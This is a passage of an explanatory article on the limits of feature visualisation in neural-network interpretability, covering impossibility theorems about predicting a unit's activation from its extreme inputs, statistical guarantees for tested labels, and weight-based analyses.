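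If the two directions are at right angles and equally long, a picture matching only one of them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to their sum. A picture matching both equally has a similarity of 1, so the search favours the combination. Someone who saw only the corn arch might think the model had learned a single strange concept. Any picture of a polysemantic unit carries this risk. In Jensen's case, we know which concepts were combined only because each direction also has its own picture.

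*SALVE*, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, *ContextBench* and *ADAPT* synthesised inputs for sparse autoencoder features in 2025 and 2026. Even these features can respond to several things. A single maximising input for the tennis feature in DINOv3 would have shown the ball but not the courts, which the feature also responds to. A single input can likewise miss part of what a neuron responds to.

Sparse autoencoders can also find easily described features in language models with random weights. A clear description or picture is therefore weak evidence that the original network learned the feature during training.

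Researchers at Goodfire argue that networks often represent a concept as a curved shape, while a sparse autoencoder is designed to find straight lines. For example, a layer might represent the orientation of an edge, θ, as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). The direction (1, 0) then has an activation of cos θ, which is highest at 0 degrees and half as high at 60 degrees. A synthesised picture for this direction shows an edge at one orientation but does not show that other orientations lie on the same circle. Pictures of several such features might suggest separate detectors, even though the layer represents one continuous quantity.

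Cammarata would rather redesign the network than add a second one to interpret it. When he changed InceptionV1's architecture but kept its size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the smaller ones, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If he is right, someone who synthesises an image for a unit in a small network and gets a sports car should check whether the unit also responds to vans before calling it a sports-car unit.

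## What can be proved about a unit from the input that activates it most?

If a search for the input that activates a unit most returns a sports car, the picture doesn't show how the unit responds to anything else, so a researcher has to try vans as well. Geirhos and colleagues asked mathematically what you can be certain of about a unit's activation on other inputs if you know exactly which input activates it most and which activates it least. They proved that for most kinds of function the answer is almost nothing. But their theorems concern guarantees, and a method without a guarantee may still be right most of the time.

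### Visualisation and understanding, defined

Let an input x be a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and scale the unit's activation f(x) so that it also lies between 0 and 1. The visualisation is then

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Suppose researchers know which input activates a unit least, which activates it most, and the activation each produces. This is more than they usually know, since a real search may stop at a local maximum. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

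Understanding a unit means being able to predict its activation, f(x), for new inputs. A decoder, D, is any rule that turns the visualisation, Φ(f), into a prediction for every input x. It could be a formula, a program or a person looking at the pictures. Its error, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖, is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activation over all inputs.

One decoder requires no insight: always guess halfway between f_min and f_max. No activation can be further from this guess than half the range. Proposition 1 says just this, that some D satisfies, for every f,

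‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Theorem 1 says that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every D, and every f in certain classes of function, the same class contains another function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, which is to say whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let m be the halfway value. Unless f is constant, some f′ with the same visualisation has an input x for which D's prediction is on the wrong side of m. In symbols,

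‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖ = 1

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Two functions of a single input show why. Take f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), which stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, and f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), which rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Whatever a decoder predicts there, it is wrong by at least 0.5 and on the wrong side of the halfway value for one of the two functions. The general proof uses pairs of functions like these.

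### From a black box to a constant

Knowing what kind of function f is might let you prove more. Geirhos and colleagues compare ten classes of function, ordered roughly from the weakest assumption about f to the strongest.

| What we know about f | Meaning | Can we predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can we tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? | Error that no decoder can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
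| Nothing (black box) | Any function | No | No | Half the range |
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps | No | No | Half the range |
| Fully trained network | The lowest possible average error on some set of data | No | No | Half the range |
| Lipschitz, with known L | f changes by at most L times the distance between inputs | No | Only if L is small | Half the range, unless L is small |
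| Piecewise affine | Flat or sloping pieces joined together | No | No | Half the range |
| Monotonic | Raising an input never lowers f, or never raises it | No | No | Half the range |
| Convex | f never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No | A quarter of the range |
| Affine, several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No | Half the range |
| Affine, one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes | None |
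| Constant | The same value everywhere | Yes | Yes | None |

"No" means that for every f, apart from a few special cases, another function in the class has the same visualisation and the decoder predicts it badly. There are more of these special cases among affine functions. The decoder may still do well on some functions in the class.

The functions f₁ and f₂ account for several rows. Both are piecewise linear and never decrease, and a network with one ReLU can compute either. Knowing that training succeeded doesn't help distinguish them unless you also know the training data, because f₁ is the best possible predictor for one dataset and f₂ for another.

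Knowing that the function is convex helps a little. Halfway between the minimum and the maximum, a convex function can't exceed the average of the two values, which rules out f₂. But the function could still be a straight line, with a value of 0.5 at that point, or it could stay at 0 until then, like f₁. The best guess, 0.25, is off by a quarter of the range in either case.

### Two pixels and one unknown

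Even a plain weighted sum of two pixels is unpredictable. Consider every function

f(a, b) = ka + (1 − k)b, with 0 < k < 1

On the unit square, where a and b each run from 0 to 1, all of these functions have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). The visualisation is therefore always two black pixels for the minimum and two white ones for the maximum. But f(1, 0) = k, and k can be anything between 0 and 1, so the same input can be close to the maximum (k = 0.9) or close to the minimum (k = 0.1).

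Dividing the earlier two-pixel unit, 3a + b, by four gives the case k = 3/4. A unit that computes a + 3b has the same visualisation. With more pixels, the visualisation shows which weights are positive and which are negative, and the range of activation gives the sum of their sizes. Neither shows how much each pixel's weight contributes to that sum.

With one input, there is nothing to divide. Only one straight line passes through the two known points, so they determine f everywhere.

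The proof for two inputs contains a small error. It lists every affine function with its minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable, but the example shows this is wrong when the maximum is at (1, 1). The negative result therefore covers more cases than those identified in the paper.

Constraining the search can make the picture more informative. With a penalty on the size of the picture, the search for the input that maximizes 3a + b ended at (3, 1), whose values are in the same ratio as the weights. Geirhos and colleagues agree that such a penalty could make affine functions predictable. But you would still have to know that the unit was affine, and units deep in a network aren't.

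### When a limit on the rate of change helps

Suppose f depends on one input, with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. L must then be at least 1, because f rises by 1 over a distance of 1. If L is exactly 1, f must rise at the maximum rate throughout, so f(x) = x between 0 and 1.

If L is 1.2, f(0.5) must be between 0.4 and 0.6, because f starts at 0 and has to reach 1. We can tell whether f(x) is closer to 0 or to 1 unless x is between about 0.42 and 0.58. If L is 2, f(0.5) can be anything from 0 to 1, and both f₁ and f₂ are possible again. In general, the limit no longer improves the guarantee once L times the distance between the two extreme inputs is at least twice the range of activation.

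A small L helps less when a function has several input variables. Geirhos and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any one pixel. Under this measure, every function in the unit-square example has L = 1, the lowest possible value, so knowing L does not determine f(1, 0). With straight-line distance, an L close to its lowest possible value would force k to be close to 1/2.

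Activations in image classifiers usually change much too fast for this to help. In the earlier example of an unconstrained search, the gradient averaged 0.001 over 150,528 pixel values, so L is at least 150. If the two extreme pictures differed by the full range of brightness at some pixel, the limit would be useful only if the activation varied by more than 75. Froese and colleagues also show that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer.

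### How much does the worst case matter?

The theorems consider the worst function and the worst input together, and an ordinary prediction may involve neither. In the unit-square example, a sensible decoder would guess (a + b)/2. Its error approaches 0.5 at (1, 0), but its average error over the whole square is at most 1/6, and the guess is on the correct side of 0.5 for at least three quarters of inputs. With more pixels, this accuracy can fall almost to chance. If a unit uses only one pixel out of 1,000, a guess based on the average brightness of all 1,000 is on the correct side of 0.5 for about 51% of random inputs.

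People did predict better than chance from synthesised images in the forward-prediction experiments. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because for every unit that people predict correctly, some other function has the same extremes and would mislead them. People can't tell which of the two they are looking at.

This matters less if training rarely produces the misleading functions. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often this happens. Proving how often would require a much better understanding of what training produces. The best available evidence is experimental and isn't encouraging, since people could predict little from synthesised images once the test photographs were less extreme.

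The theory also suggests that people should find simpler units easier to interpret. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used 84 InceptionV1 units that already had human interpretability scores. For each unit, they started searches from the 20 photographs that activated it most and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.36). But the correlation weakened when they included more of the search, and another measure of the path's straightness had no relationship to the scores. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

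### Natural inputs and more examples

The theorems cover every possible input, including noise and half-blended pictures that no camera would produce. Restricting the predictions to photographs doesn't restore the guarantee. For any photograph other than the two extreme inputs, a ReLU network can have the same minimum and maximum and give that photograph any activation in between. A guarantee would require an assumption about how the unit's activation varies among photographs, and nobody has established such an assumption for ordinary trained networks.

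Adding more examples doesn't solve the problem either. Two simple functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still differ near them. A handful of dataset examples has the same limitation.

Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski (2010), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*, show how many examples a guarantee can require. Suppose f is a function of d variables that never falls when a variable rises. Estimating the average of f over all inputs to within an error of ε takes at least 2ᵈ(1 − 2ε) values of f in the worst case. For 20 pixels and an error of 0.1, that is about 840,000 values, and predicting f at every input is at least as hard.

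This is because each value of f reveals little about the others. If f is 0 for a picture, it must also be 0 for any picture in which every pixel is at least as dark, and if f is 1, it must also be 1 for any picture in which every pixel is at least as bright. Neither value determines f for the remaining pictures. An opponent who knows how you choose your pictures can arrange the values so that each one determines f for at most 1/2ᵈ of all inputs.

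Choosing the inputs at random defeats this opponent. About 1/ε² random inputs are enough to estimate the average activation with an error of about ε, regardless of the number of pixels, so 100 inputs give an error of about 0.1. The average activation doesn't describe a unit, but we can use the same method to estimate the share of inputs for which a description is correct, because that share is also an average.

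### A guarantee for descriptions tested on data

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a positive result of this kind. A unit counts as active or inactive on each image, for example active on the 5% of images with the highest activations. A label such as "curve facing left" is correct for an image if the unit is active and the label applies, or if neither is true. If the label is correct for some share of n random images, its accuracy on all images from the same source lies within

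√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of that share, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and a probability of 95%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. Someone who uses the same images to choose the best of 1,000 labels has to replace δ with δ/1,000, which increases the margin to 2.3 points. The result holds for any unit, however complicated.

High accuracy can still be uninformative. If a unit is active on 5% of images, a label that never applies is 95% accurate. Recall (how often the unit is active when the label applies) and precision (how often the label applies when the unit is active) are better measures, but each uses only some of the images. If the label applies to one image in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 provides about ten images for estimating recall, with a margin of error of 43 percentage points, and 500 for estimating precision, with a margin of 6. In simulations by Yan and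 colleagues, estimates of recall for rare concepts were also much less reliable than estimates of precision.

The guarantee covers only images from the same source as the test images, so it can't rule out a trigger that never appears there. A label chosen from a list may also describe the unit poorly, even if it is the best one available. Synthesized images can help researchers find a description missing from the list.

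### What the weights can add

Anyone who runs a synthesis search has access to the network and can run it on any input x to find f(x). The theorems limit what a person can infer from the pictures alone. They don't rule out a description based on the weights.

For some designs, the weights give an exact description. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying a step such as ReLU. They show that any output of such a layer, leaving out biases, is a sum of squares:

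f(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

Each v is a fixed pattern, and λ sets how strongly a match with that pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, 2ab equals ½(a + b)² − ½(a − b)². The output is high when both inputs are large and have the same sign, and low when they have opposite signs.

Among inputs of the same overall size, the pattern with the highest λ activates the unit most and the pattern with the lowest λ activates it least. If the unit has only two inputs, these patterns account for all the terms, so the visualisation determines the function completely. If it has more, the visualisation gives two of the terms, and the rest have to be computed from the weights. In small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, Pearce and colleagues found that few of the terms were large, and that keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The formula describes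 only one layer at a time, and ordinary ReLU layers have no such formula.

In principle, the distribution of activating images that EnergyDPS approximates contains far more information than a single maximiser. Rearranging its formula, q(x) = p(x)·exp(βf(x))/Z, where p describes natural images, gives

f(x) = [ log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Z ] / β

so someone who knew both distributions exactly could work out f for every natural image, up to a constant. A few sampled pictures don't provide that knowledge. The proofs in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* concern how close the samples stay to natural images, not how well a viewer can predict f. No later theorem appears to guarantee such predictions from synthesised images of an ordinary deep network.

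Attribution has a similar limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods whose scores add up to the difference between the network's output for an input and its average output for some baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients, two widely used methods, have this property. Suppose a model has one input, with f(0) = 0.2 at the baseline and f(0.5) = 0.6. The score is 0.4 whether f is rising or falling at 0.5, so it can't show whether a slightly larger input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, such scores can be no better than random guessing at questions like this. They recommend running the model on many changed versions of the input.

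### Using a picture as a hypothesis

The same advice applies to synthesised inputs. The theorems support Geirhos and colleagues' recommendation to treat a picture as a hypothesis. Tests on real inputs can then show how often the description suggested by the picture is correct.

Researchers should write the description before looking at the test images, since otherwise they may fit it to those images. The test should include random images and images from several levels of activation. If the feature is rare, researchers should collect extra images that contain it and count how many activate the unit. Editing the feature into or out of photographs tests whether it causes the response, even if no available photograph contains it.

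These checks matter even more when someone else supplies the network, because the supplier can alter it to make a unit's visualisation misleading without changing its behaviour on ordinary images.
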